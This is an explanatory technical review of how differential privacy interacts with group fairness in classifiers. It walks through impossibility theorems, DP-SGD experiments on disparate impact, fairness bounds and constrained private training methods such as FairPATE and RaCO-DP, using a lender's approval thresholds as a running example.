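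2. **Every possible classifier must be fair everywhere.** Suppose the algorithm guarantees a fair classifier on every dataset. Any classifier that it ever produces could also have come from any other dataset, so that classifier has to be fair on all of them.
3. **Only constant classifiers are fair everywhere.** If a classifier is not constant, there is some kind of applicant in one group whom it approves and some kind in the other group whom it refuses. Imagine a population that consists half of the first kind and half of the second. The approval rates are 100% and 0%. If both kinds include some people who would repay, the true positive rates are also 100% and 0%.

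The algorithm can therefore produce only constant classifiers, so it can never do better than trivial accuracy.

Loosening the thresholds doesn't help. The disparity in step 3 is 1, so the argument works for any Δ below 1. It works for ε = 1,000 as well as ε = 1, because step 1 requires only that e^ε be finite. More data wouldn't help either, because Agarwal already gives the algorithm the entire distribution. The theorem can't measure the damage done by noise, because it holds however weak the privacy guarantee is and depends entirely on the difference between a tiny probability and zero.

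The earlier proof contains an error in its conditional probabilities. Cummings and colleagues took a classifier that was fair on one distribution and constructed a neighbouring distribution on which it was meant to be unfair, with true positive rates slightly below and slightly above 1/4. Agarwal recalculated the two rates and found that both equal 1, so the classifier is fair there too. The newer proof doesn't need an unfair neighbour, because step 1 connects each dataset to all the others.

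### Dropping the premises one at a time

**Pure privacy.** If δ is above zero, an outcome can have a probability of up to δ on one dataset and zero on its neighbour, so step 1 fails. An algorithm can then be private, always fair and not constant. Suppose the lender chooses a rule before seeing the data, such as approving everyone above a certain income. The algorithm counts how many training records would have to change before the rule's approval rates differed by more than 0.05. It adds random noise between −14 and 14 to this count and releases the rule if the total is above 14. Otherwise it approves everybody. If the rule breaks the limit on the training data, the count is zero and the total can't exceed 14, so the algorithm never releases an unfair rule. If the count is above 28, it always releases the rule. If the noise follows a truncated Laplace distribution, a range of 14 is enough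 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, which is the lender's privacy budget.

A positive δ makes such algorithms possible, but not every private algorithm with a positive δ is one. DP-SGD has a positive δ, but its Gaussian noise can in principle produce any parameters from any data, so DP-SGD alone cannot guarantee a fair model on every run.

**Fairness on every run.** The probabilities in step 1 are positive, but they can be extremely small. If two datasets differ in 2,000 records and ε = 1, the theorem guarantees only that a classifier's probability on the second is at least e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ times its probability on the first, a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹. Probabilities that small don't matter if the algorithm is allowed to fail once in a billion runs. Cummings and colleagues also show that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability, and they give an efficient algorithm that does this while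 still making useful predictions.

A limit remains when changing a single record changes which outcomes are fair. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) proves one for a different problem, choosing a site for a facility that serves people along a line. In the proof, people live at the two ends of the line in almost equal numbers, so one person's move shifts the majority, and with it the fair location, to the other end. Any mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy then chooses an unfair location on at least one of the two datasets, before or after the move, with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1.

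A disparity threshold usually conflicts less with privacy. In a training set with 400 people from group B, changing one record changes B's approval rate by about 0.0025. If the algorithm is trained for a disparity of 0.03, about eight records must change to reach the 0.05 limit. The corresponding factor is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, so privacy no longer forces frequent failures. A developer can therefore reduce the conflict by training for a stricter limit than the requirement sets.

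**No restriction on the population.** The population in step 3 contains only two kinds of people, which no lender will encounter in practice. Suppose the lender knows that, at every income level, the shares of A and B earning more than that level differ by at most 0.05. Then every rule with a single income cut-off meets the disparity limit. The lender can choose the most accurate cut-off using a method with pure differential privacy, and the result will be fair on every run. Fairness then depends on the assumption instead of a fairness check, so the lender needs evidence for the assumption from outside the private data. Agarwal leaves open which realistic restrictions are enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

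Newer results relax several premises together. Xue and Yu allow δ above zero, assume that the outcome probabilities vary smoothly with the features, and prove that their algorithm meets a demographic parity limit with high probability. They divide its excess error into four parts: the error due to the difficulty of the classification problem, the error added by learning privately, the error added by enforcing fairness without privacy, and the further error added by enforcing fairness privately. Only the last part requires both constraints. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) bounds the expected disparity of a private classifier, with noise that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N) for N records. Going from 10,000 records to a million reduces that noise about eightfold. But individual runs can exceed the threshold even when the expected disparity is below it, so the lender has to check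 the model it obtained.

The impossibility theorem does not rule out such a check. It concerns algorithms that must be fair whatever data they receive, while a checker examines one trained model on one population. The lender can train with ε = 1, measure the disparity on held-out applicants and discard the model if it fails. The theorem would apply only if the lender also wanted pure differential privacy for the held-out applicants and a check that never passes a model that is unfair on their records. Training and checking would then form a single algorithm of the kind that Agarwal rules out. The lender's requirement permits a positive δ and a 5% probability of wrongly passing a model, so neither condition holds.

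### Rare subpopulations when δ is above zero

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, prove a result that doesn't require δ = 0 or fairness in every run. They measure unfairness by the accuracy gap, which is the error rate on rare subpopulations minus the overall error rate. They assume a population with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones. The number of rare subpopulations grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so each has few or no training records. Everyone in a subpopulation has the same correct label, which can't be inferred from the labels of other subpopulations.

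Their first theorem covers algorithms with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on any subpopulation with more than one training record. For any target error below 2.5%, there are populations on which the overall error stays within the target but the accuracy gap is at least 0.5. The proof also assumes that no label has more than a 10% chance of being correct for a rare subpopulation, which requires at least ten labels.

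The proof uses the fact that a private algorithm can't rely on a single record. If a subpopulation has only one training record, changing that record's label produces a neighbouring dataset, and the algorithm must behave almost as it did before. Its chance of predicting the correct label is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the record, plus δ. With ten equally likely labels, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this limit is 27%. The overall error stays low because few people belong to rare subpopulations.

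For example, a training set might have a million records, with 20,000 rare subpopulations that together make up 2% of the population. Each rare subpopulation then has one training record on average, but by chance about 37% have none and another 37% have exactly one. If there are ten equally likely labels, an ordinary algorithm that memorizes every record makes mistakes only on the unseen subpopulations. It guesses wrong on 90% of those, so its error rate on rare cases is about 33%. A differentially private algorithm with ε = 1 also fails on at least 73% of the subpopulations with one record, which raises its error rate on rare cases to at least 60%. If it makes no mistakes on the common subpopulations, its overall accuracy is still at least 98%.

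The published proof needs some repair, although the conclusion survives:

- No algorithm with such a small δ can always be right about a rare subpopulation with two records, because changing both labels changes only two records. The argument needs accuracy only on the common subpopulations.
- The proof allows the rare subpopulations to make up as much as 26% of the population. A gap of 0.5 on that share would by itself cause an overall error of at least 13%, so the share has to be below 5%.
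- The proof uses ten rare subpopulations for every training record. Nearly all of them are then absent from the training data, and an algorithm without any privacy would fail on them too. In the example above, privacy accounts for about 27 of the 60 percentage points.

The effect is smaller for a lender with only two labels, repay and default. The second theorem of Sanyal and colleagues covers two labels and allows some mistakes on common subpopulations, but the largest gap it can guarantee is about 1/6. It applies to subpopulations with up to roughly 0.69/ε records. That limit is six records at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 the theorem covers only subpopulations with no records in the training data. A direct calculation is more informative at the lender's privacy budget of ε = 1. If both outcomes are equally likely and a subpopulation has one record, an algorithm with pure differential privacy errs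 on it with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27%. The minimum is 12% with two records and 0.7% with five.

Sanyal and colleagues give an example of an algorithm that reaches this limit for subpopulations with a single record. It flips each training label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), then predicts the majority label among each subpopulation's records. The prediction for a single-record subpopulation is wrong exactly when the algorithm flipped that record's label, but the flips rarely change the majority among thousands of records. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm flips 47.5% of the labels but errs at most 5% of the time on subpopulations with more than 6,000 records.

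Sanyal and colleagues also prove a converse, that under very strict privacy, fairness can improve as accuracy falls. When ε is small enough, the algorithm can't learn the common subpopulations either, so it loses its advantage on them. With 100,000 records, eight common subpopulations and 20% of people in rare ones, this theorem takes effect at an ε of about 0.00008. Even then, its upper bound on the accuracy gap falls by no more than a third, so the theorem doesn't establish equality. Equality is easy to reach only at ε = 0, for instance by approving every applicant.

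The main way to avoid this result is to collect more records from rare subpopulations, since the minimum error falls quickly with each added record. Another is to use features that let the model generalize across subpopulations. The theorems treat each subpopulation as an unrelated item to memorize, but a self-employed baker in a small town may repay loans much as other self-employed people do, and a model can learn that pattern from all of them without relying on any one record. In practice, the effect of private training also depends on more than subpopulation size. When Sanyal and colleagues divided a set of celebrity photographs into small subpopulations in two different ways, private training caused a large accuracy gap under only one of them.

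The result also concerns a disparity affecting rare subpopulations, whereas the lender's requirement concerns the difference in approval rates between groups A and B. Each group has hundreds of held-out applicants and can contain rare subpopulations. If these are equally common in both groups and the model treats them the same way in each, the approval rates can match even though the model misclassifies most people in the rare subpopulations. A lender that wants to protect those people has to name them as a group in the requirement and limit their error rate.

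## How much private training changes disparity in experiments

The impossibility proofs rely on extreme populations or on guarantees that must hold in every run. A lender that trains an ordinary model with DP-SGD also needs to know how private training usually affects disparity. Since 2019, researchers have compared private and non-private models on photographs, tweets, X-rays, census data and court records. Some found that private training widened the gaps between groups, some found no change, and some found that it narrowed them.

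### Why small groups can lose more

Suppose a lender publishes the number of people in a group who received a loan and protects this count with Laplace noise, a common choice for pure differential privacy. One person can change the count by at most one, so a guarantee of ε = 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14. An error of 14 people changes the approval rate by 28 percentage points in a group of 50 and by 0.3 points in a group of 5,000. The amount of noise needed to hide one person doesn't depend on the group's size, so it distorts the smaller group's rate far more.

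Correcting the noisy counts can make the problem worse. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) explains that replacing negative counts with zero introduces a bias. At ε = 0.1, a true count of 5 becomes about 8 on average after this correction, while a count of 5,000 stays correct on average. The paper also describes research on school funding in which some districts systematically received less money under noisy census data than they would have under the true data.

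In DP-SGD, clipping adds a second disadvantage for small groups. Records that the model predicts poorly have longer gradients than records it predicts well. With a clipping limit of 1, gradients of length 3 and length 12 both shrink to length 1, so the second record no longer has four times the influence of the first. Poorly predicted records often come from small groups, because the training data contains few similar cases.

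In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed how clipping and noise combine. They cut the number of 8s in the training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. A random batch of 256 images then contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. After clipping, the 8s in a batch could together move the sum of the gradients by at most two or three units in any direction, compared with about 28 for each other digit. The noise in every direction had a standard deviation of 0.8.

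Without clipping or noise, the model correctly classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Clipping alone lowered the figure for 8s to 93%, as did noise alone. With both, at ε = 6.23, the model correctly classified only 77% of 8s but still 98% of 2s. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the 8s' long gradients can overcome the noise if they aren't clipped. In the fully private run, the average gradient for 8s was still 110 units long after 60 passes through the data, so the model still made large errors on them. But clipping let each image contribute only one unit to the correction.

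The same pattern appeared among groups of people. One model classified faces by gender after training on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces. Another classified the sentiment of tweets after training on 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both cases, private training reduced accuracy much more for the smaller group. Group size was not the only factor. In a set of nature photographs, the private model did well on reptiles despite having few examples of them. A private language model predicted the next word better than a non-private one for users with very small vocabularies, because it favoured very common words.

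These results established that DP-SGD can seriously harm small groups, but the face and tweet experiments used severely imbalanced data. The majority outnumbered the minority by about 60 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in the lender's held-out sample. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also measured only differences in accuracy and left other kinds of fairness to later work.

### Whether better training removes the effect

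If private training harms small groups by slowing down learning, it should harm them less when the model has already learned most of what it needs. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They took models pretrained on 14 million public images and used DP-SGD to train them further on two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

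Berrada and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. At ε = 8, the private model reached an AUC of 89.2% on CheXpert, compared with 90.0% for the same model trained without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, the private model reached 79.5% and the non-private model 81.1%. The researchers trained each model 20 times and compared its AUC for the whole population with its AUC for subgroups defined by age and sex and, on MIMIC-CXR, by race and type of insurance. The gaps between population and subgroup AUC were not systematically larger for the private models than for the non-private ones, even in small subgroups.

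The batches in this experiment contained 4,096 images, so a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about 41 records to each. The same group would contribute two or three to the batches of 256 that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used, so noise of similar size matters much less in the larger batches. The larger batches and extra steps take more computing power. Private training on CheXpert at ε = 8 took 42 hours on Google's specialized chips, compared with about one hour without privacy.

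The evidence is weaker at the lender's privacy budget of ε = 1, where AUC fell to 86.3% on CheXpert and 76.4% on MIMIC-CXR. Berrada and colleagues think their finding also holds at smaller values of ε, but the largest subgroup gap on MIMIC-CXR grew as they lowered ε from 8 to 0.5. The privacy guarantee covers only the X-rays, not the pretraining images, so a lender copying this method would need a model pretrained on relevant data that it did not have to protect.

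Berrada and colleagues also trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. At ε = 8, the private model was 81% accurate and had larger accuracy gaps between categories than the non-private model, which was 93% accurate. But when they stopped training the non-private model early, at about 80% accuracy, its worst category did about as badly as the private model's. They conclude that the larger gaps come from lower overall accuracy and are not specific to privacy.

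This comparison helps explain the cause, but it doesn't solve the problem for a lender. If privacy lowers accuracy and lower accuracy widens the gaps, privacy still leaves the worst-served group worse off. The comparison does suggest recovering the lost accuracy by other means, such as pretraining. However, it doesn't hold for very small groups. When Berrada and colleagues cut the number of cat photographs to about 500, the private model never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%. This agrees with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues on rare subpopulations, but nobody can yet calculate how many records a real group needs to avoid this outcome.

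Choosing better training settings is another possible remedy. Many early experiments reused the settings that worked best without privacy, and de Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this caused most of the harm. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested the idea on six datasets at ε = 5. They varied the learning rate, batch size, length of training, clipping limit and two other settings, for up to 384 combinations per dataset in private training. They then compared the most accurate non-private model, a private model with the same settings, and the most accurate private model.

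With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap, the difference in accuracy between two groups, on four of the six datasets. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six, but it eliminated the widening on only one, Compas, which contains court records. On MNIST with few 8s, tuning raised overall accuracy from 90% to 92%, while the gap between 2s and 8s stayed above 0.33. Tuning is still better than reusing settings because the most accurate private settings had more consistent accuracy gaps, but it uses some of the privacy budget.

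Demelius and colleagues also tested a variant of DP-SGD that scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. This leaves the direction of the summed gradient nearly unchanged, so hard records keep their relative influence. After tuning, the variant significantly reduced the accuracy gap on two datasets and made no significant difference on the other four. On MNIST the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.26, still almost three times the non-private gap of 0.09.

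### Accuracy gaps and approval gaps

The lender's requirement limits the difference in approval rates, which can change in the opposite direction from the accuracy gap. The table below shows both for the models that Demelius and colleagues selected by accuracy. "Reused" means the private model trained with the non-private settings. The table omits LSAC, a set of bar exam results, because the paper gives conflicting figures for its accuracy gap after tuning.

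| Dataset and groups | Accuracy gap: non-private | Reused | Tuned | Demographic parity disparity: non-private | Reused | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), by sex | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
| Compas (re-arrest), by sex | 0.049 | 0.115 | 0.027 | 0.264 | 0.050 | 0.270 |
| ACSEmployment (having a job), by vision difficulty | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.385 | 0.414 | 0.410 |
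| CelebA (gender from photographs), by eyeglasses | 0.054 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.399 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 8 | 0.088 | 0.334 | 0.363 | – | – | – |

On Compas, reusing the settings more than doubled the accuracy gap but cut the demographic parity disparity from 0.264 to 0.050. Privacy would therefore seem to harm fairness if a researcher measured only accuracy, but to help it if they measured only the rate of positive predictions. Both changes occurred because the untuned private model had learned so little that it predicted "no re-arrest" for almost everyone. This made the rates of positive predictions similar for men and women, but the model was right more often about women, who had fewer re-arrests. Its overall accuracy was 55%, little better than giving everyone the same prediction. After tuning, accuracy returned to 65% and the demographic parity disparity to 0.270.

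On the four datasets for which the table gives a demographic parity figure, tuned private training changed the disparity by at most 0.025 in either direction, which is small compared with the non-private disparities of 0.17 to 0.40. Even without the privacy requirement, none of these models would have met the lender's limit of 0.05.

Small differences in the table should be read with caution. Demelius and colleagues trained each selected model five times, and five runs can easily miss a real effect. They also did not correct their significance tests for the large number of comparisons, so some of the significant results are probably due to chance.

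The X-ray results don't show how much private training changes disparity in approval rates either. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so a lender's model could have an AUC of 80% in both groups and still approve 60% of one and 30% of the other.

Even studies that all measure accuracy can define disparity differently. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes fairness within one private model from an unequal loss of accuracy when a private model replaces a non-private one. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% in group A and from 80% to 78% in group B. Privacy has reduced accuracy more in group A, but the gap between the groups has narrowed from 10 points to 7. Fioretto and colleagues describe a similar measure called excessive risk, which is the increase in a group's expected loss (the error score that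 training minimizes) due to privacy. A private model can have equal excessive risk in both groups and still be as unfair as the non-private model. The lender's disparity threshold applies to the private model itself, so comparing it with a non-private model can help explain a failure but doesn't change the result.

### How the size and shape of the data matter

For some simple models, more data guarantees that privacy has little effect on fairness. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove a limit on how far the two can drift apart. Their main example is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a score. To make the model private, they train it normally and then add Gaussian noise to its parameters. The proof has three steps:

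1. **Decisions change only near the cut-off.** A small change in the parameters can reverse a decision only if the model was not very confident about it. For each group k, a number χₖ measures how easily decisions could change. It is small when the model is confident about most people.
2. **The noise moves the parameters only a limited distance.** With probability 1 − ζ, this distance is at most Λ√(32p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training records. Λ and μ describe how steep and how curved the loss function is.
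3. **The product limits the change in fairness.** Multiplying the distance by χₖ gives the largest possible change in group k's fairness, which Mangold and colleagues measure as the difference between the group and the whole population.

The limit is inversely proportional to nε, the number of training records times the privacy budget, so ten times as many records give roughly the same limit at a tenth of the budget. At ε = 1, the limit that holds with 99% probability was about 0.10 for demographic parity on a version of CelebA with 182,339 training records, and 0.0026 on a census dataset with 1.5 million records.

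The lender compares two groups, so the possible changes in both groups add up. Its disparity could change by up to 0.195 on CelebA but only by about 0.005 on the census data. If a non-private model had a disparity of 0.04, the census result would guarantee that the private model's disparity stayed below 0.05, but the CelebA result would not. With a tenth of the CelebA records, even the limit for a single group would be close to 1, the largest possible change.

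In practice the changes were much smaller than the limit. Mangold and colleagues trained 100 private models for each setting and found that their fairness approached the non-private level as the data grew, at about the predicted rate. They could make the limit much tighter by using the exact difference between the private and non-private models, but a lender normally can't publish that difference without breaking the privacy guarantee. The proof also requires a loss function with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have, and finding a tight limit for them remains an open problem. The result limits only the change caused by privacy, so if a non-private model has a disparity of 0.30, its private counterpart can be just as unfair.

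The shape of the data affects whether disparity rises or falls. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues study this in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) using Chernoff information, a measure of how easily the best possible classifier can tell two outcomes apart. Higher values mean fewer errors. They calculate it for each group and track how the difference between groups changes as they add noise to everyone's features.

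For one feature with a bell-shaped distribution, a group's Chernoff information is d²/(8σ²), where d is the distance between the average good borrower and the average bad one, and σ is the standard deviation around each average. Adding noise with variance η² changes it to d²/(8(σ² + η²)). This invented example assumes that half of each group would repay, each group has its own best cut-off, and η² = 1.

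| | Group A: d, σ | Group B: d, σ | Errors before noise (A, B) | Errors after noise (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise creates a gap | 8, 2 | 2, 0.5 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 3.7%, 18.6% |
| Noise removes a gap | 4, 2 | 2, 0.5 | 15.9%, 2.3% | 18.6%, 18.6% |

Group B is the same in both rows. Its good and bad borrowers have similar scores, and the classifier can tell them apart only because scores vary so little within each type. A small amount of noise removes that advantage. Group B then falls behind A in the top row, where the two started level. In the bottom row, where B started ahead, it drops to A's level, so the equality there comes almost entirely from worse decisions about group B.

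Nichani and colleagues prove that with such distributions, the difference in Chernoff information can rise and then fall, drop to zero before rising again, or decline steadily. In the second pattern, they found cases where noise gave better fairness at the same accuracy. In the third, accuracy fell too fast for noise to have this benefit. On real data, their estimate of the difference stayed nearly flat for Adult and declined for MNIST, where they assigned pairs of digits to two artificial groups.

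This method can show a developer which group depends on fine distinctions that noise would blur, but it doesn't predict the effect of DP-SGD. Nichani and colleagues add noise to the features instead of the gradients, so there is no clipping. They also assume a separate classifier for each group and examine a measure related to equal opportunity, not demographic parity.

Adding noise only to the group labels has a different effect and can reduce disparity. In local differential privacy, people randomize their own data before anyone collects it. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) applies this only to the sensitive attribute. With two equally large groups and ε = 1, each person might report their true group with 73% probability and the other group otherwise. If the true repayment rates are 60% and 30%, the rates in the recorded groups are about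 52% and 38%, so a model that uses the recorded group has a smaller difference to learn. In the paper's experiments, this reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy. But the privacy guarantee doesn't cover incomes or repayment histories, and the method doesn't help a lender that already leaves the group out of training.

### Consequences for the thresholds

No experiment supports a standard allowance for the effect of privacy on disparity. The best starting point is a non-private model trained on the lender's own data, as long as the lender keeps it internal and accounts for any use of its results. If that model has a disparity of 0.17, as on Adult, a looser privacy budget is unlikely to bring it below 0.05, and the lender needs a method that reduces disparity directly. If the disparity is 0.03, a change of 0.025 like the one on ACSEmployment would make the private model fail. That change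 occurred at ε = 5, so a lender that requires ε = 1 should test at ε = 1.

The experiments also suggest adding an accuracy floor for each group, because the lender's overall floor can miss the kind of harm that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found. If 20% of applicants are in group B, a model that is 84% accurate in group A and 64% accurate in group B is still 80% accurate overall. It would fail a 75% floor applied to each group.

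If a small group fails that floor, collecting more records from it can help as much as relaxing ε. For a published count, the noise as a share of a group of n people is √2/(εn), so doubling the group's records reduces this relative error as much as doubling ε. DP-SGD has no exact formula like this, but more records from the group also give it more weight in every batch.

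## Finding a model that may pass: frontiers and constrained training

A lender that has set its thresholds and measured a non-private model still needs a private model that might meet all three thresholds. It can first estimate which combinations of disparity, privacy and accuracy its data allow. It can then use one of several training methods to target a chosen disparity limit while keeping the privacy guarantee.

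### Tracing the frontier with private models

A model is on the frontier if no other model dominates it, which means being at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. Suppose the lender trains four models at ε = 1, with these invented results:

| Model | Disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Q | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| R | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| S | 0.07 | 0.82 |

R dominates S because it has a lower disparity and a higher accuracy. P, Q and R are on the frontier, and only Q meets the lender's limits of 0.05 for disparity and 0.80 for accuracy. If the lender had not trained Q, it would still have reason to look between P and R.

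Yaghini and colleagues traced frontiers like this in 2023 by training many private models with different settings and discarding the dominated ones. One of their two methods, FairPATE, extends PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), an alternative to DP-SGD. PATE works as follows:

1. Split the private records into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled public example and let them vote on its label. If a noisy count shows too little agreement, skip the example.
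3. Otherwise, add noise to the vote counts and give the example the winning label.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the labelled public examples and release only the student.

Each person's record affects one teacher and therefore one vote, so moderate noise can hide its effect. FairPATE also discards a label if it would push the disparity among the labels given so far over the limit. This check uses only the noisy label and public information, so it adds nothing to the label's privacy loss. Yaghini and colleagues also count less privacy loss for a discarded label than for a kept one. This is harder to justify because, when there are only two possible labels, discarding one can reveal which it was.

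Their other method, FairDP-SGD, adds a penalty to the error that DP-SGD minimizes. The penalty is a weight λ times the model's largest disparity on a public dataset. Measuring disparity on public data uses none of the privacy budget, but λ doesn't directly set a limit on disparity, so the developer has to choose a value, train the model, measure the disparity and try again.

Both methods also filter the finished model's answers, counting past decisions and withholding any answer that would push the disparity over the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the model has approved 45 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. Approving the next applicant from A would raise the disparity to 0.055, so the filter would withhold that answer. It would also withhold a refusal for the next applicant from B, but would allow a refusal in A or an approval in B.

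Because of this filter, the face classifier in the earlier example answered only 84% of queries under a disparity limit of 0.05 and 89% under 0.10. A lender using such a filter couldn't leave 16% of its applicants without a decision. If loan officers handle those cases, the limit no longer applies to the final decisions. The withheld answers are mostly approvals in one group and refusals in the other, so officers who made the same decisions as the model would bring the disparity back.

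Withheld answers also make accuracy figures hard to compare. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, one FairPATE model had a disparity of 0.01 and an accuracy of 83.8%, but it answered only 78% of queries. Another had a disparity of 0.2 and an accuracy of 82.9%, and it answered 97%. Because the two accuracy figures cover different sets of queries, they don't show that the fairer model is more accurate.

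Yaghini and colleagues conclude that FairPATE performs better than FairDP-SGD, especially with larger privacy budgets. But at the lender's budget of ε = 1, FairDP-SGD did much better in their tests on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. When both methods had a disparity of 0.10 and answered every query, FairDP-SGD was 88.8% accurate and FairPATE 73.8%. This is not surprising, because PATE divides the private data among its teachers and can label few examples on a small budget.

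Both methods need public data that resembles the private data and records each person's group. A lender without such data may still learn something from a frontier traced on another dataset. Yaghini and colleagues found frontiers with very similar shapes on UTKFace and FairFace, two face datasets on which they predicted gender and compared racial groups. But the accuracies differed, and the frontiers for other tasks had different shapes. A public credit dataset could therefore help a lender or regulator estimate how quickly accuracy falls as the disparity limit tightens, but it would not show whether the lender's own data allow an accuracy of 0.80.

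### Estimating the attainable disparities

Tracing a frontier by training dozens of models is slow. A measured frontier also contains sampling error, so the same models can produce different curves on two held-out samples. Taufiq and colleagues address both problems, though without a privacy guarantee. For each level of accuracy, they estimate a range that should contain the lowest disparity a given type of model can reach.

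Taufiq and colleagues start from the usual penalized objective, prediction error plus λ times a measure of disparity. Normally each value of λ requires a separate model. They instead train one neural network on many values of λ, which it takes as an extra input. The developer can then change λ to get a different balance of accuracy and disparity without retraining. In their experiments, training this network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 67 hours for 40 separate models. They then use held-out data to calculate the range.

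The upper end of the range comes from a trained model's held-out results. If they show, with 95% confidence, that the model has an accuracy of at least 0.80 and a disparity of at most 0.04, then a disparity of 0.04 is attainable at that accuracy, because this model attains it. This reasoning works for any model, but a poorly trained one gives a less informative upper end. The confidence level applies to a model chosen before looking at the held-out results. A lender that tries many values of λ on the same sample and keeps the best one needs a wider margin.

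The lower end is much less certain. If the best model found has a disparity of 0.07, a better-trained one might have 0.04. A valid lower end has to allow for this unknown difference. Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training a few more models separately and moving the lower end down until none of them falls below it. With two extra models, this changed the result for 2 of their 12 curves. They also prove that the difference shrinks as the training data grows, but only if the model has the lowest possible disparity on the training data at the required accuracy. Neural network training doesn't guarantee this.

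Failing to find a passing model doesn't prove that none exists, because established methods often miss better models. Taufiq and colleagues compared several of these methods with the estimated ranges. One was adversarial training, which penalizes a model when a second model can guess people's groups from its outputs. 45% of its results were above the upper end of the range, as were 35% of those from a method that adjusts finished models. In those cases, a fairer model of at least equal accuracy very likely existed.

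To show that a combination of thresholds is impossible to meet, the lender needs a proof that covers every model, such as the base-rate calculation. But a combination that no proof rules out may still be unachievable in practice. On the Adult census income dataset, none of the methods that Taufiq and colleagues tested reached a theoretical frontier proposed in earlier research.

A lender that requires ε = 1 can use a range estimated without privacy to rule out targets, but not to show that private training can meet them. If no model of a given type can combine a disparity of 0.05 with an accuracy of 0.80, no privately trained model of that type can either. But private training may fail to achieve a combination that ordinary training can. The range also comes from private records, so the lender should keep it internal or count it against the privacy budget.

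### RaCO-DP

With FairDP-SGD, the developer has to guess a penalty weight that will produce the required disparity. RaCO-DP, which Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the developer enter the limit and adjusts the weight during training. It minimizes the prediction error ℓ(θ) of a model with parameters θ, subject to a set of limits Γⱼ(θ) ≤ γⱼ. For the lender, each Γⱼ is a difference in approval rates and each γⱼ is 0.05. The algorithm combines these into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

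L(θ, λ) = ℓ(θ) + Σⱼ λⱼ (Γⱼ(θ) − γⱼ).

Each λⱼ is a penalty weight that can't be negative. Training adjusts θ to make the expression smaller and λ to make it larger. While the model breaks a limit, the weight for that limit keeps rising, which increases the penalty. Once the model is within the limit, the weight falls.

DP-SGD can't handle such limits directly because it needs a separate gradient for each record. One applicant's effect on an approval rate depends on how many others in the batch belong to the same group. RaCO-DP solves this with a small noisy table, or histogram. Each training step works as follows:

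1. Draw a random batch.
2. For each group, add up the predicted probabilities of approval and refusal. An applicant from A with a 70% predicted probability of approval adds 0.7 to "A, approved" and 0.3 to "A, refused". Add Laplace noise to every total.
3. Calculate each person's gradient for the prediction error and for the penalties, using the noisy totals wherever the calculation needs a group's size. Clip these gradients, add them up, add Gaussian noise and update the model, as in DP-SGD.
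4. Calculate the disparity from the same noisy totals and update the penalty weights. If the disparity is 0.12 and the limit is 0.05, the weight rises in proportion to the excess of 0.07. If the disparity is 0.03, the weight falls in proportion to 0.02.

The limits increase privacy loss only slightly because the algorithm needs just one noisy histogram per step. Each person belongs to one group, and their predicted probabilities add up to 1, so adding or removing a person changes the whole histogram by at most 1, however many groups it contains. Both updates reuse the noisy totals, which causes no further privacy loss under the post-processing property. The noise has to match the definition of privacy, though. If neighbouring datasets differ by one changed record, as in this paper, rather than by an added or removed one, the histogram can change by up to 2.

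Noise makes the measured rates least accurate for small groups. But the weights change gradually, so some of these errors cancel out over many steps.

Yaghini and colleagues tested logistic regression on three tabular datasets, covering incomes, credit card defaults and Parkinson's disease, at values of ε from 0.5 to 9. At any given disparity and ε, RaCO-DP was more accurate than the earlier private methods and often nearly as accurate as training without privacy. They attribute this to favourable conditions. The datasets have many records, and the models have few parameters and converge within a few dozen steps, so each step can use a large share of the privacy budget.

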